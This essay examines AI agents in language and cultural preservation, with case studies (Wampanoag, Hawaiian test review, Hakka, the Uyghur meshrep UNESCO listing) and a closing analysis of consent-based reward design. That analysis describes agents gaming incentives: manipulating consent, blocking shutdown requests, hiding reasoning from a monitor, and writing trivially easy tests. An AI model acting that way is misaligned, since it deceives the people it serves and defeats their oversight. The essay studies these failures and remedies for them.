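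Four Wampanoag communities now take part in the Wôpanâak Language Reclamation Project. Its *Project History* says their mission is to restore fluency and make the language "a principal means of expression". According to the Mashpee Wampanoag Tribe's *Wampanoag Language Reclamation Project*, the board and language committee come from tribal households whose members enrol as language students. This is sensible, because an AI meant to defer to a language's speakers has nobody to consult when none are left, and people committed to learning the language are the nearest equivalent. It does leave out community members who care about the language but have no time for classes.

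The project opened an immersion school in 2016. Cultural Survival describes the school's first-graders praying with their teacher, and reports that for more than four centuries Wampanoag children had not received most of their schooling in the language. By 2022 the school took children aged 3 to 10, according to New America's *Native Language Reclamation Through Early Childhood Education* (2022). Instructors also teach a class for elders, based on what the elders ask to learn. Chitnis describes a Wampanoag woman holding a sign that reads "Now I can pray in my language".

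The Christian Science Monitor's *The Mashpee Wampanoag Tribe reclaims its language* reports more than 100 speakers, while New America describes the head of the school as one of the few people with advanced fluency. Both can be right, because people can pray or greet a neighbour in a language long before they can argue in it. But the Wampanoag have said they want the language as a principal means of expression, so advanced fluency matters a great deal to them. An agent that concluded from the Miami case that Indigenous communities don't care about fluency would serve the Wampanoag badly. Baird is also open to outside measurement. In *Mashpee Wampanoag teacher helps design national survey of Indigenous languages*, Geist (2024) interviewed her about her part in the survey.

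### Records made without consent

Baird had to work largely from a Bible that the minister John Eliot translated in 1663 to convert Native people to Christianity. The Solutions Journal notes that she was well aware of the irony. She also had wills, deeds and petitions, some of which Wampanoag people had written for their own purposes. Much of the early record of myaamia likewise comes from missionaries. Nobody in the seventeenth century followed anything like free, prior and informed consent, and no speaker could have foreseen an immersion school in 2016.

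This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to make consent the test of preservation, because if Eliot had needed the community's permission and not received it, Baird might have had too little to work with. It also suggests that an archive nobody uses for a century is not necessarily a failure, since a child born in 2150 might learn the language of the 400 speakers from the ministry's 200,000 hours of recordings.

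Successful revivals are a biased sample, because people seldom hear about the archives that nobody used. Records were also not enough on their own. The Myaamia records lay in collections until Costa and Baldwin each spent years working on them, and Baldwin's family then had to speak the language at home. Requiring consent need not reduce the number of records, because people who control their recordings may be willing to make more.

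Still, some communities will refuse, and their descendants may lose something as a result. An agent should tell the 400 speakers about Wôpanâak before they decide whether to allow recording. It could also offer a compromise, such as recordings that each family keeps and nobody else may hear for fifty years. If they still refuse, what their descendants might want seems too uncertain to justify recording the speakers anyway.

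Old records also reflect their makers' priorities. L. Frank, an artist and activist who studies Tongva, a language of the Los Angeles area, told Leonard about a historical recording in which a scientist reads out the date and place over an old man's speech. Someone had decided that the label mattered more than the man's words. If an agent filled the gaps in Wôpanâak by imitating Eliot's Bible, children would learn to talk somewhat like a Puritan minister, which would be the same sort of mistake on a larger scale.

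### A test in Hawaiian

In Hawaii, the staff of KĀʻEO, a testing programme for children in public schools that teach through Hawaiian, have tried using AI while keeping control of the result. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann, 2025) describes the problem the staff wanted to solve. The question writers are experts in Hawaiian and in teaching, but not in the statistics of testing, and the lead statistician does not read Hawaiian. She could see that a question was producing odd results but often not why, and translating everything into English would have burdened a small team and exposed secret test content.

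In October 2025 the project team took 58 such questions, in Hawaiian language arts, mathematics and science. They loaded the questions, along with statistics, writing guidelines and examples of good questions, into NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents its user supplies. The tool looked for causes that several questions shared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with no direct access to the secure questions, then turned the technical findings into plain briefs for the question writers. One reviewer checked the statistics, and KĀʻEO staff checked the language and cultural content. No brief reached a writer without the staff's approval.

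The process produced six briefs. One covered two third-grade questions on which strong students did hardly better than weak ones. NotebookLM attributed this to near-synonyms that differ only in subtle points of grammar or context, which not all classes had learned. In mathematics, it found questions that required several calculations for a single answer, and the brief recommended splitting them into parts.

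But NotebookLM also treated some Hawaiian constructions as errors, though Hawaiian speakers prize the skill of using them. Staff noticed and kept that guidance out of the writers' training. If an agent had been free to edit the test and rewarded for questions that separate strong students from weak ones, it might have removed the Hawaiian that the schools most want children to master, and the test's statistics would have improved.

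All six briefs passed review without major changes. That is modest evidence, since Kūkea-Shultz works for the programme and Brockmann was its contractor, and they had not yet tested whether the rewritten questions work better. Their control over the data was also incomplete, because Anthropic's standard terms allowed it to keep for thirty days whatever Claude processed. Newer models may well read Hawaiian better than these tools did, but staff would still need the final say, because deciding which distinctions an eight-year-old should know partly decides what Hawaiian will be like in future.

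Who should have the final say is less clear outside an established programme. The 22 teachers on Oʻahu who took part in *Whose Knowledge Counts?* designed tools for checking AI-generated teaching material. Some wanted state education officials to oversee such a tool, others wanted no government involvement, and a third group preferred to leave oversight to each school. Most of the teachers also found a maths problem about picking pineapples offensive because of the fruit's association with colonization, but some saw no bias in it.

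Several teachers wanted to judge a source by its genealogy, meaning who wrote it, who taught that person, and who taught the teacher. Traditional stories and proverbs vary from one practitioner to another, so there is often no correct version for an agent to check against. A database could record a chain of teachers, but people who know the tradition would still have to decide whether to trust a particular teacher. The teachers also complained that image generators made Hawaiian life look old-fashioned. A request for a picture of *hukilau*, a way of fishing with nets, first produced something like a historical engraving.

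### More text, less variety

Hakka is a Chinese language whose speakers in Taiwan have been shifting to Mandarin, partly because of television, migration and marriage outside the group. To judge whether AI is helping, Chang (2026) proposes in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* looking at whether people can find knowledge through Hakka, finish real tasks in it, come across it in public, help shape it, and share new material. An agent could generate a million pages of Hakka in an afternoon, and Chang rejects the volume of such text as a measure.

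Chang would count switching between languages only when it happens because the Hakka tool works badly, since bilingual people switch for many good reasons. Hakka also has several regional varieties, and a fluent assistant that nudged everyone towards one of them could make the language more widely used but less diverse. He cites a study of more than 880,000 texts in which language models preserved the meaning of what they rewrote but made its style less varied. Chang wants researchers to check how many local features survive rewriting, and to distinguish standard forms that a user asked for from those the system imposed.

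He would judge community authority by whether speakers' corrections change the system, rather than by the number of consultation meetings. This is a good test and easy to run. But his paper is a framework with eight hypotheses and no data, so nobody yet knows whether AI has had any of these effects on Hakka.

### Communities that limit writing and publication

Some communities aim for less text in or about their languages. Cochiti Pueblo in New Mexico teaches its language, a variety of Keres, only through speech because its leaders decided against writing it. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre has built a language called palawa kani from fragmentary records of several older ones, and it asks outsiders to get permission before using it. In 2012 it asked the Wikimedia Foundation to take down Wikipedia's article on the language. The foundation refused, arguing that copyright cannot cover a whole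 language.

The Miami Tribe takes a middle position. Anyone can use its online dictionary, but a 2013 agreement with the university forbids reprinting or distributing the Myaamia Center's materials without the Tribe's written consent. This resembles the control required under the CARE principles. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* reports that teachers from a Hawaiian immersion programme hesitate to put their own materials online because they fear that hostile readers will misuse them.

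A textbook that would be an achievement for a Hakka teacher would be a breach of trust at Cochiti. Suppose an agent scores its work as

$$S = a \times \text{children in lessons} + b \times \text{pages published}.$$

Both communities want $a$ to be positive, but $b$ may be positive for one and has to be negative for the other. If the agent learned its weights from ten communities, five of which valued a page at +1 and five at −1, it would set $b$ at zero and be indifferent to publication, which is wrong for all ten. More data about other communities would not correct this. The agent has to ask the community it works for before it prints anything.

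### Scoring by a community's own aims

The 400 speakers might tell the agent that they want a school, prayers at funerals, and children who greet their elders in the language. The agent can measure some of this directly by counting the children in the nursery or the funerals where somebody prayed. It should agree on the measures with the speakers before starting work and report each result separately, as with the four CARE tests.

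Measures must also change as a community's aims change. Shea and colleagues altered their camp surveys every year as the teaching changed, so they could not compare one year with another. That is acceptable for a tribe studying its own camps, but an agent that chooses the questions could cheat by replacing any on which it did badly. The speakers should therefore approve each change, and the agent should ask the old and new questions side by side for a year. Suppose 60 per cent of families say they use the language at home. The next year, 62 per cent say so when asked the same question, but 75 per cent do when asked a new one that also counts greetings. Because the agent asked both questions, the speakers can see that use rose by 2 points rather than 15.

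Other aims are harder to specify. No list of behaviours captures being "of one mind and one heart", a phrase from another of the Tribe's research questions. Researchers can ask people in a survey whether they feel they belong, and first-time campers did report less belonging than returning campers. But children who felt at home were more likely to return, so the difference does not show that the camp increased belonging. The Tribe sometimes leaves an aim open on purpose. Students in the heritage programme finish with a project that gives back to the community, and according to Aacimotaatiiyankwi (2026), a Myaamia community website, they may define giving back however they want. An agent that fixed the definition in advance to score the projects would take that choice away from them.

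People can imagine some results only once the work is under way. At a meeting in 2018, the chief of the Miami Tribe invited citizens to share Myaamia words they had learned, and twenty people lined up. Several said that in earlier years they could never have imagined it, so nobody could have made it an objective when the programme began.

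## Whether consent prevents staged culture and unused archives

In 2018, twenty Miami citizens lined up to share words in their language because they wanted to. An official who wanted a photograph could have staged the same line. Basing AI preservation goals on consent is attractive partly because it should rule out such staging. Letting the people who practice a culture decide how it is preserved should prevent anyone from freezing it into a display or reducing it to a pile of recordings, because they would refuse.

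Whether consent prevents staged culture depends on how the display comes about. A consent requirement clearly forbids displays that outsiders impose without asking, provided somebody can enforce it. It is less clear that the requirement helps when people sign because they are in no position to refuse. If the bearers of a tradition freely choose to perform for visitors because they like the money or the applause, there may be nothing to prevent.

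### The meshrep nomination

A meshrep is a gathering of Uyghurs, a Turkic Muslim people of whom about 11 million live in Xinjiang, in north-west China. Neighbours eat, play music, dance, joke and tell stories, and an informal court deals with community problems. *Extracting Cultural Resources* (Morgret, 2018), a report for the advocacy organisation Uyghur Human Rights Project, describes a revival in the city of Ghulja in the 1990s. Meshrep groups there discouraged drinking and drug use and organised a football league for local boys. The authorities banned the gatherings in April 1995. That August they took over the football field for military exercises, and people marched in protest. The next day, long before UNESCO was involved, local television broadcast a "meshrep" staged by a professional song-and-dance troupe.

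The cultural department of the Xinjiang government nominated the meshrep for UNESCO's urgent list in 2009, as file 00304. UNESCO's *Evaluation of the nominations for inscription* (2009) records that China then asked to postpone the decision for a year so that it could answer points raised during the examination. Like every nomination, the file had to include evidence of the community's participation and consent. The committee listed the meshrep in November 2010, so it evidently did not think this evidence was weak enough to refuse the file. Harris and Kamalov's *Nation, Religion, and Social Heat* (2020) adds that the submission emphasised how meshrep build communities and drew on the work of Uyghur scholars. This was a limited form of participation, because the scholars were not the people who would have to ask the police for permission to meet.

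One of the two examiners was Rachel Harris, a professor of Uyghur culture at the University of London. According to Morgret, the file attributed the decline of the meshrep to young people's preference for other entertainment and did not mention government restrictions. Harris thought the small, informal gatherings were in no danger of dying out on their own. She named other threats, including Chinese-language schooling, the relocation of Uyghur communities, and limits on religious practice and large gatherings. She also noticed that the word "Muslim" appeared only once, in connection with ritual bathing, although many meshrep include prayers and sermons. The cultural department replied that its restrictions would do no harm and that communal prayers and sermons do not take place at meshrep.

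Harris advised against listing. UNPO's *East Turkestan* (2010), a press release from the exiled World Uyghur Congress, quotes her fear that listing would promote "folklorised representations of meshrep traditions" while the grassroots gatherings stayed under threat. The other examiner, Chun In Pyong, blamed modern entertainment more than the government, but he also warned that listing could make an improvised event fixed and artificial.

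The World Uyghur Congress accused China of banning the meshrep while claiming to protect it, but nevertheless welcomed the listing as UNESCO's recognition of the danger to Uyghur culture. Even a free vote on listing the meshrep might therefore have produced a large majority in favour, but it would not have addressed the problem of who would be allowed to hold a meshrep afterwards.

### After the listing

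Harris and Elkun (2023) describe what followed in *The Complicity of Heritage*, also written for the Uyghur Human Rights Project. Tahir Imin, a Uyghur intellectual now in the United States, told them that permission for one televised meshrep cost 100,000 yuan, nearly 15,000 dollars, and that only county governments could apply. Officials visited villages beforehand to decide on the songs and clothes. In late 2014 a county governor wrote on his blog that his government had organised a series of meshrep, with compulsory public dancing, to keep religious extremism out of society. An agent that measured preservation by counting meshrep would have recorded these government-organised events as an improvement.

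Meanwhile, the police arrested people who had organised their own meshreps. In May 2017 they detained sixteen members of a long-standing group in Kashgar that had raised money for charity, and courts later sentenced fourteen of them to prison on charges concerning gatherings held before 2014. They also detained twenty members of a group that university teachers had organised in Ghulja. The dance show "Forever Meshrep" has toured abroad since 2013, and China Daily's *Meshrep* (2020) illustrates its description of the UNESCO-listed tradition with a photograph of that show.

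The Chinese government denies destroying Uyghur culture. Harris's *Uyghur Heritage under China's "Antireligious Extremism" Campaigns* reports the government's claim that state management protects the culture from religious extremism and hostile foreign forces. According to City News Service's *Meshrep Lives on in Desert Oasis, and through New Bearers*, the meshrep tradition still shapes daily life in villages, towns and city neighbourhoods across Xinjiang. China Daily's *Xinjiang* credits community groups, cultural centres and dedicated practitioners with keeping it alive.

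The 2023 report comes from an organisation that campaigns against Chinese policy, and it relies heavily on interviews with exiles and on news reports that outsiders cannot easily check. Imin is its only source for the price of a permit, for example. But some of the evidence of compulsion comes from other sources. The governor described his own campaign. Morgret cites a government list of 75 signs of extremism, one of which is refusing to attend a "normal meshrep", and a Xinjiang university notice forbidding students to attend meshrep that the university considers illegal religious gatherings. She also cites a Uyghur writer in a Hong Kong outlet who said that local people supported the dancing campaign but acknowledged that the dancing was mandatory. Some villagers may well have enjoyed themselves, so Chinese press accounts of lively gatherings could be accurate, but they are little evidence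 of whether anyone was free to stay at home.

### Which part of consent failed

Uyghurs could not safely refuse, so their consent was not free. Holding their own meshrep could lead to prison, and avoiding the official one could mark them as extremists. The 2014 dancing sessions were displays imposed on them. The nomination is better described as having consent on paper. The authorities had already banned meshrep in Ghulja and detained the organisers when they filed the nomination in early 2009. Deadly violence in Ürümchi and mass arrests of Uyghurs followed that July, while UNESCO's examiners were still assessing it. Villagers would have taken a serious risk by opposing the government's nomination.

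A signature carries little information when refusing to sign is dangerous. Suppose half the people in a district favour a staged meshrep. If refusal is safe, and 95 per cent of supporters and 10 per cent of opponents sign the consent form, about 90 per cent of the signatures come from supporters. If refusal is dangerous, perhaps 90 per cent of opponents sign as well, and the supporters' share falls to 51 per cent. The official collecting the signatures then learns little from them, and better forms or more of them would not help.

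Public endorsements have the same defect. The New Yorker's *UNESCO’s Quest to Save the World’s Intangible Heritage* says that some performers have come out of the camps to promote ethnic harmony for the state, which gives China "a fig leaf of community consent". An interviewee told Harris and Elkun that after the singer Sanubar Tursun left a camp, the government restored her grandfather's house and named it a family culture and art museum.

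The consent was probably not well informed either. The scholar Musapir argues that official heritage language alienates Uyghur villagers. Jones (2023), in *strange culture*, praises a section of Musapir's article about how the term for intangible heritage becomes "strange culture" in translation. People can hardly weigh a proposal if its main term confuses them. But a clearer translation would have made little difference while the villagers could not refuse, so the lack of freedom was the most important failure.

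There was also no safe way to withdraw. A UNESCO spokesperson told the US broadcaster VOA that the organisation shares reports from civil society with the member state concerned. This is a reasonable courtesy between governments in ordinary cases, but here it meant that the state would receive any complaint made about it.

Somebody must therefore look beyond the paperwork if a consent requirement is to block displays that have consent on paper. Harris saw the problem in 2010 because she asked whether people could still gather. In 2012 she returned to a village in southern Xinjiang where she had attended meshrep before. The organisers had not dared to hold one since her last visit, three years earlier. They tried again for their foreign guests, and several hundred people came, but the police stopped it after an hour. The police's intervention is better evidence than signed consent forms, and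 an AI agent could apply the same check. Before it helps to stage anything, it should find out whether people can hold the event without permission and stay away from the official version without penalty. If they can't, the agent should not help to stage the show, however many of them have signed.

No consent rule for heritage projects would have made the police tolerate a village meshrep, so the threat to these grassroots gatherings would have remained. The Uyghurs needed freedom of assembly and the release of the organisers, which an agent with a cultural budget cannot provide.

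### Shows that people choose

About 300,000 Uyghurs live in Kazakhstan, and some of them have revived the meshrep on their own initiative. Harris and Kamalov describe these gatherings as exciting evenings of singing, dancing and joking among men, not staged spectacles. The men have nonetheless deliberately made the meshrep into heritage. They have a formally appointed anthem, whose words a Uyghur intellectual wrote in 1968 about refugees camping in the woods after crossing from China. Some gatherings ban alcohol. Uyghurs elsewhere have criticised the men for singing and dancing during a national tragedy.

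The men in Kazakhstan made the meshrep more fixed by adding an anthem and a set of rules, but they chose these themselves and can argue about them on the drive there. Being fixed therefore can't by itself be what is wrong with a display. Morgret makes a similar point about critics of the shows in Xinjiang, who accept that practices change but object that practitioners have no say in what their own practices mean.

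Payment alone is not a reason to condemn a performance either. In the early 2000s, Harris found musicians in Xinjiang earning a good extra income by playing at meshrep that she considered vibrant living traditions. Performing for tourists is a harder case, because they don't know the songs and would prefer not to listen to them for six hours.

Suppose the 400 speakers vote by secret ballot to stage their wedding dance for visitors, three evenings a week for ten weeks each summer. They choose the programme and keep the ticket money. A visiting anthropologist sees a forty-minute version with a fixed text and calls it museumification. The dancers regard the show as a summer job and say that the real dance takes place at weddings.

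The anthropologist and the dancers disagree partly about a fact, which is whether the living practice has turned into a display. If people still dance at weddings, and singers there still add verses about the neighbours, the speakers have added a display and kept the living practice. Anyone can check this by going to a few weddings, and an outsider may be the first to notice a change. But the bearers should decide whether a change matters. *You shall sing and dance* (2020), a study based on fieldwork in Xinjiang and among Uyghurs abroad, shows how badly this can go when others decide for them. It reports that the state defines the staged versions as authentic, while elders and practitioners regard them as fake.

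In 2009, UNESCO evaluated a festival elsewhere in China, the New Year of the Qiang people in Sichuan. In its draft decision, it recorded that Qiang representatives had consented to the nomination, but cautioned that the plans for tourism and museums could diminish the festival's meaning for local people. It asked China to ensure that such projects primarily served the needs of the Qiang. The caution was sensible even with consent, because people can agree to a plan and be wrong about its effects.

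The summer show could have such an effect. If the village has six weddings a year, a child there can see sixty weddings in ten years, and three hundred shows. She may well learn the forty-minute version of the dance from the shows, and stop singers at weddings who depart from it. This could happen without anyone imposing it or voting for it. The agent should therefore report each year on what happens at weddings as well as on ticket sales, and the speakers should vote again after seeing the report.

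They also need an alternative to performing. Suppose dancing in the show pays 3,000 euros a season and teaching children to dance pays nothing, and forty people sign up to perform. If the ministry then offers the same wage for teaching and twenty-five of them switch, most of the troupe had signed up for the wage rather than to perform. Their first choice was free by the usual test, since nobody would have punished them for refusing, but it was a poor guide to what they wanted for the dance.

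Even with good information and a real alternative, the speakers might decide to drop the dance from weddings and keep only the show. That would be museumification, and consent would not prevent it. The agent would not have failed, but the ministry should not report that the wedding dance is thriving. Blocking the show would mean making people dance at their weddings to satisfy somebody else's idea of a living culture, which is uncomfortably close to what the county governor did.

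### Agreeing to be recorded

Consent does even less to prevent a language from being archived but not passed on. If all 400 speakers understand exactly what the ministry's archive is for, agree to be recorded, and hold the passwords, nobody is wronged, but there are still no new speakers. To become a speaker, a child needs an adult to talk to them in the language for hours a day over several years, and signing a recording form doesn't commit anyone to that.

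Recording can even take up time that children need with speakers. A child who learns the language by spending three hours a day with a grandparent, 300 days a year for five years, needs 4,500 hours. The 200,000 hours that the agent records in a year would be enough for 44 children, taught one at a time. The speakers may have agreed to every session without anyone showing them this comparison, which they would need to see before signing for their consent to be properly informed.

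Morgret writes that official preservation of the meshrep consists mainly of filming, categorising and documenting the events, and of supporting professional performances. One of the organisers whom Harris met in 2012 told her, "Our young people are not learning how to play meshrep anymore." They were not learning because the village had stopped holding meshreps, and filming the last one would not have helped them, even if every villager had gladly agreed to it.

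Records can also change a practice. The muqam are long suites of Uyghur classical music, and musicians traditionally developed their own repertoires and passed them to their students. From the 1950s, Chinese musicologists and expert Uyghur performers collected and edited them into a standard set of twelve, which became a cherished symbol of Uyghur identity. But the editors removed some religious elements so that the songs could go on the radio, and in a 2001 recording the official troupe sang "friends" where the text had "Allah". Some of the performers who had helped to make the record had little control over its becoming the standard, and were frustrated that institutions now passed on a fixed repertoire.

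Sometimes the bearers want an archive. An old singer with no pupils may want her songs recorded but not want to teach. People who expect nobody to speak their language for a generation may want to leave records for descendants who could revive it, as the Wampanoag revived theirs from old documents. In these cases the agent should make the best recordings it can, on the bearers' terms. The result is an archiving failure only if the ministry counts the recordings as keeping the singing alive.

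Persecution gives people another reason to want records, because it may stop them from practising their culture at all. Harris's Newlines Institute article *Uyghur Heritage and the Charge of Cultural Genocide in Xinjiang* recommends that American institutions support the documentation and translation of Uyghur heritage. Harris and Elkun report that in 2016 the folklorist Rahile Dawut brought village muqam singers and storytellers to a professional studio in Ürümchi. The authorities later arrested and sentenced two of the technicians and confiscated the recording equipment. Dawut has been in detention since 2017.

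Such recordings are dangerous to the people in them. The men in Kashgar went to prison for gatherings held at least three years earlier. If one of them had agreed in 2013 to let an agent film the group, his consent could have been free, prior and as informed as possible, and the film would still have been evidence against him in 2017. More consent forms would not have protected him. The agent would have had to leave out names and faces, keep the files where the police could not get them, and delete them when he asked. If it could not do these things, it should not have filmed him, even with his permission.

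## Consent as a permission, as evidence and as a reward

If an agent declines to film a man who has agreed to be filmed, its objective must include something besides his agreement. Designers can treat consent as a condition on acting, as evidence of what people want, or as the thing that earns the reward. An agent that worked hard at its objective would treat the 400 speakers quite differently in each case.

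Let $v(a)$ be what a project $a$ is worth to the community, and $p(a)$ the chance that the community consents when the agent proposes it. If every consent earns the agent one point, it proposes the project with the highest

$$p(a),$$

and the project's worth doesn't come into it. If consent is a permission, a project that people refuse does not happen and is worth nothing, so the agent proposes the one with the highest

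$$p(a)\,v(a).$$

If consent is evidence, the agent does not know $v(a)$ and treats the community's answer, $c$, as a clue to it. It then takes the action with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}[v(a) \mid c].$$

This last rule does not forbid any project. A refusal might lower the agent's estimate of a project's value from 8 to 3, but the agent would still go ahead if it valued doing nothing at 0. Designers who want a refusal to be final also need the permission rule.

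Treating a permission as evidence of consent is also a mistake. According to *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), vetoes, default rules and access permissions show who controls a decision, but none of them is by itself evidence of consent. For example, people in the village may not have pressed the agent's stop button since March because they don't know where it is. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what AI agents may do, similarly recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

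### Two projects

Suppose the agent can propose one project this year. A nursery staffed by grandmothers is worth 8 to the community, but it requires a lot from people, so the chance of consent is 50 per cent. A wall calendar with a proverb for each month is worth 1 and has a 95 per cent chance. An agent that earns a point per consent proposes the calendar, because it expects 0.95 points from the calendar and 0.5 from the nursery. It could do the same every year for a decade and collect nine or ten consents, by which time the youngest speaker would be 55. If consent is a permission instead, the agent scores each project by its expected worth to the community. The nursery then scores $0.5 \times 8 = 4$ and the calendar 0.95, so the agent proposes the nursery.

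The permission rule is clearly better, but suppose the agent can also run a campaign of visits and letters that raises the nursery's chance of consent to 90 per cent. The agent's expected value rises from 4 to 7.2, so the campaign is worth running if it uses up less than 3.2 of that value. The agent that earns a point per consent has less reason to run it, since even at 90 per cent the nursery would score below the calendar. An agent that needs consent as a permission therefore still has a motive to secure it, and that motive is strongest when a valuable project faces real opposition.

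Some of this persuasion would be welcome. If half the village opposes the nursery because of a rumour that it will replace the bus, the agent ought to tell them that the bus is staying. But the expected value is 7.2 whether the agent persuades people by correcting a rumour or by frightening old people with talk of dying languages.

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a close parallel. A robot at a concert gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. It gains a point for serving a guest who has a wristband and loses one for serving a guest who doesn't. At the door, it loses a point if it asks for identification, or if a human, who checks 1 per cent of guests, catches it in a mistake. Giving wristbands only to guests who look adult earns the robot about 0.5 points per guest, while giving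 them to everyone earns 0.99, so it gives them to everyone. The designers meant the wristband as a condition for serving drinks, but the robot made nearly everyone meet that condition.

### Paying for a refusal

The simplest remedy is to pay the agent the same for either answer. This is a version of what Armstrong and O'Rourke call *indifference*. If the nursery earns 8 points when the speakers accept it and 8 when they refuse, the agent expects

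$$8p + 8(1-p) = 8$$

whatever $p$ is, and a campaign gains it nothing.

Unfortunately, an agent with full compensation for refusals also gains nothing by asking well. It has no reason to hire an interpreter, repeat the meeting for people who missed it, or find out why people said no. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make the same criticism of indifference methods for off switches, which remove the motive to influence a person's instruction but give the agent no motive to inform the person. They add that an agent with the standard version effectively plans as if the instruction to stop could not come. Suppose Project C would move all 400 speakers into one new village. It would be worth 20 if they agreed, but there is only a 2 per cent chance that they would. Under the permission rule it scores 0.4. An agent with full compensation for refusals scores it at 20, and would propose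 it every year even though the speakers have told it to stop.

The reward for a refusal must also account for refusal taking less effort to carry out. If running the nursery takes effort worth 2 to the agent, equal rewards leave it with 6 after a consent and 8 after a refusal. It would then do better by making refusal more likely, for example by sending a dull letter in small print. The reward for a refusal should be 6, but the designers have to estimate the effort to set it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that this makes indifference brittle, because a slight extra burden on one option tips the agent toward the other, and an exactly indifferent agent often has no defined choice. The brittleness seems tolerable here. If the designers misjudge the effort by 0.1, a campaign that raises the chance of consent by 40 percentage points gains the agent only 0.04, compared with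 3.2 under the plain permission rule, and few campaigns would take less effort than that gain is worth.

Cruder incentives do more damage. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes an agent in a grid world that must cross a tile where it may receive a request to shut down. If the designers penalise it for ignoring requests, it detours to press a button that blocks them. If they reward it for accepting requests, it goes back to trigger more. In the village, a penalty for overriding refusals might produce an agent that calls the meeting during the harvest, when nobody can come to object. A bonus for respecting refusals might produce one that sends the council absurd proposals so that it has more refusals to respect.

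Hudson's own solution lets the agent ignore a request without penalty, and scores each plan by what it would achieve if the agent did ignore it. The agent therefore gains nothing by blocking requests, and a small bonus gives it a reason to accept them. This produced the intended behaviour in grid worlds, and a version written into the prompt sharply reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to stop a monitor from catching them and shutting them down. The solution would transfer only partly to consent. The score still leaves out the chance of refusal, so Project C would still score highest. Hudson also notes that the method does not discourage the agent from preventing requests when it loses nothing by doing so. For example, the agent has to hold the village meeting on some evening, and it loses nothing by choosing one when the nursery's opponents are away.

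### Leaving changed minds out of the score

Designers can instead change which effects of an action count. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of an agent's surroundings *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by steering it on purpose. People's preferences are their main example. A *path-specific objective* counts only those effects of an action that do not run through the delicate part. For the nursery, the designers would replace the actual chance of consent with $p_0(a)$, the chance if the agent had taken some default action, and score

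$$p_0(a)\,v(a).$$

The campaign may raise the real chance to 90 per cent, but $p_0$ stays at 50 per cent and the score stays at 4, minus the cost of the campaign.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but somebody is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, but if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short one, though presumably one would want it to help the person. Likewise, if the speakers came to accept the nursery by themselves, the designers could update $p_0$ and the agent could respond to the change.

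The score depends on the default. If the default is silence, $p_0$ describes people who have heard nothing about the nursery, and an honest explanation that would raise the chance to 70 per cent earns the agent no more than a misleading one. A better default is an explanation from the speakers' own adviser. The score is then $0.7 \times 8 = 5.6$, and the agent gains nothing by adding letters of its own. But once the agent has spoken, nobody can observe what the speakers would have thought if it had kept quiet. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot in general identify such effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. The ministry could instead poll the village after the adviser's talk, before the agent makes contact, and use that figure. The poll is a cruder measure and will go out of date, but people can check it.

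Removing the motive to change preferences doesn't stop an agent from changing them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated systems that recommend articles to users. It slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method is safe only where unintended influence does little harm. How far that holds for a village that hears from the agent every week depends on how the village's preferences change over time.

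### Letting someone else ask

A ministry can also separate the people who ask for consent from those who benefit from it. The agent designs the nursery, the speakers' adviser presents it and collects the answer, and the adviser's fee does not depend on the answer. This fits the UN Working Group's guidance on independent advisers.

The nearest technical version is *decoupled approval*, a 2020 proposal that Farquhar and colleagues describe, in which the agent gets its reward for a different action from the one it took, so it gains nothing by influencing the judgement of its actual action. A related method rewards the agent for what an overseer thinks of a step in advance, and never for how things turn out. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on a language model that first wrote tests for a computer program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, the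 model learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. With the new method, it wrote proper tests and better programs. An agent that drafts the questionnaire on which its next grant depends is in much the same position.

Their method removes the agent's motive to influence a decision in advance, for instance by sending friendly letters for a year before a vote. It leaves a motive to mislead whoever approves the current step, as they acknowledge, so the adviser is still needed at the meeting. It may also reduce performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise as good.

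Separation has practical drawbacks too. The adviser knows less about the nursery than the agent does and must rely on the agent for most of the facts. If the ministry pays them both, the adviser may guess which answer will bring more work. The speakers should therefore choose the adviser, and the fee should come from a fund that the ministry cannot cut after a refusal. This arrangement is slower and more expensive than letting the agent ask for consent, but it is the only one of these remedies that removes the motive to persuade and still leaves someone to explain.

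### Consent as evidence

All these remedies work against a motive that arises because the agent takes the nursery's value as known. If the value is 8 whatever the speakers answer, every refusal is a loss. Suppose instead that 8 is an average. Half the time the nursery would be worth 18, and half the time it would do harm worth −2, perhaps because of an old quarrel between two families. The speakers know which case they are in, and consent only if the nursery is good. An agent that opens it without asking can expect 8. If it asks and accepts the answer, it can expect $0.5 \times 18 = 9$. If it asks but talks most of the opponents round, so that consent rises to 90 per cent, it gets

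$$0.5 \times 18 + 0.4 \times (-2) = 8.2.$$

Persuasion now costs the agent 0.8, because it spoils the information.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a framework, CIRL, based on this idea. A human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The reward depends on the situation $s$, the human's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$, and $\theta$, which represents what the human values. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a range of guesses about it and revises them as it watches her act. The shared reward gives her a reason to teach the robot what she values, and gives the robot a reason to learn it.

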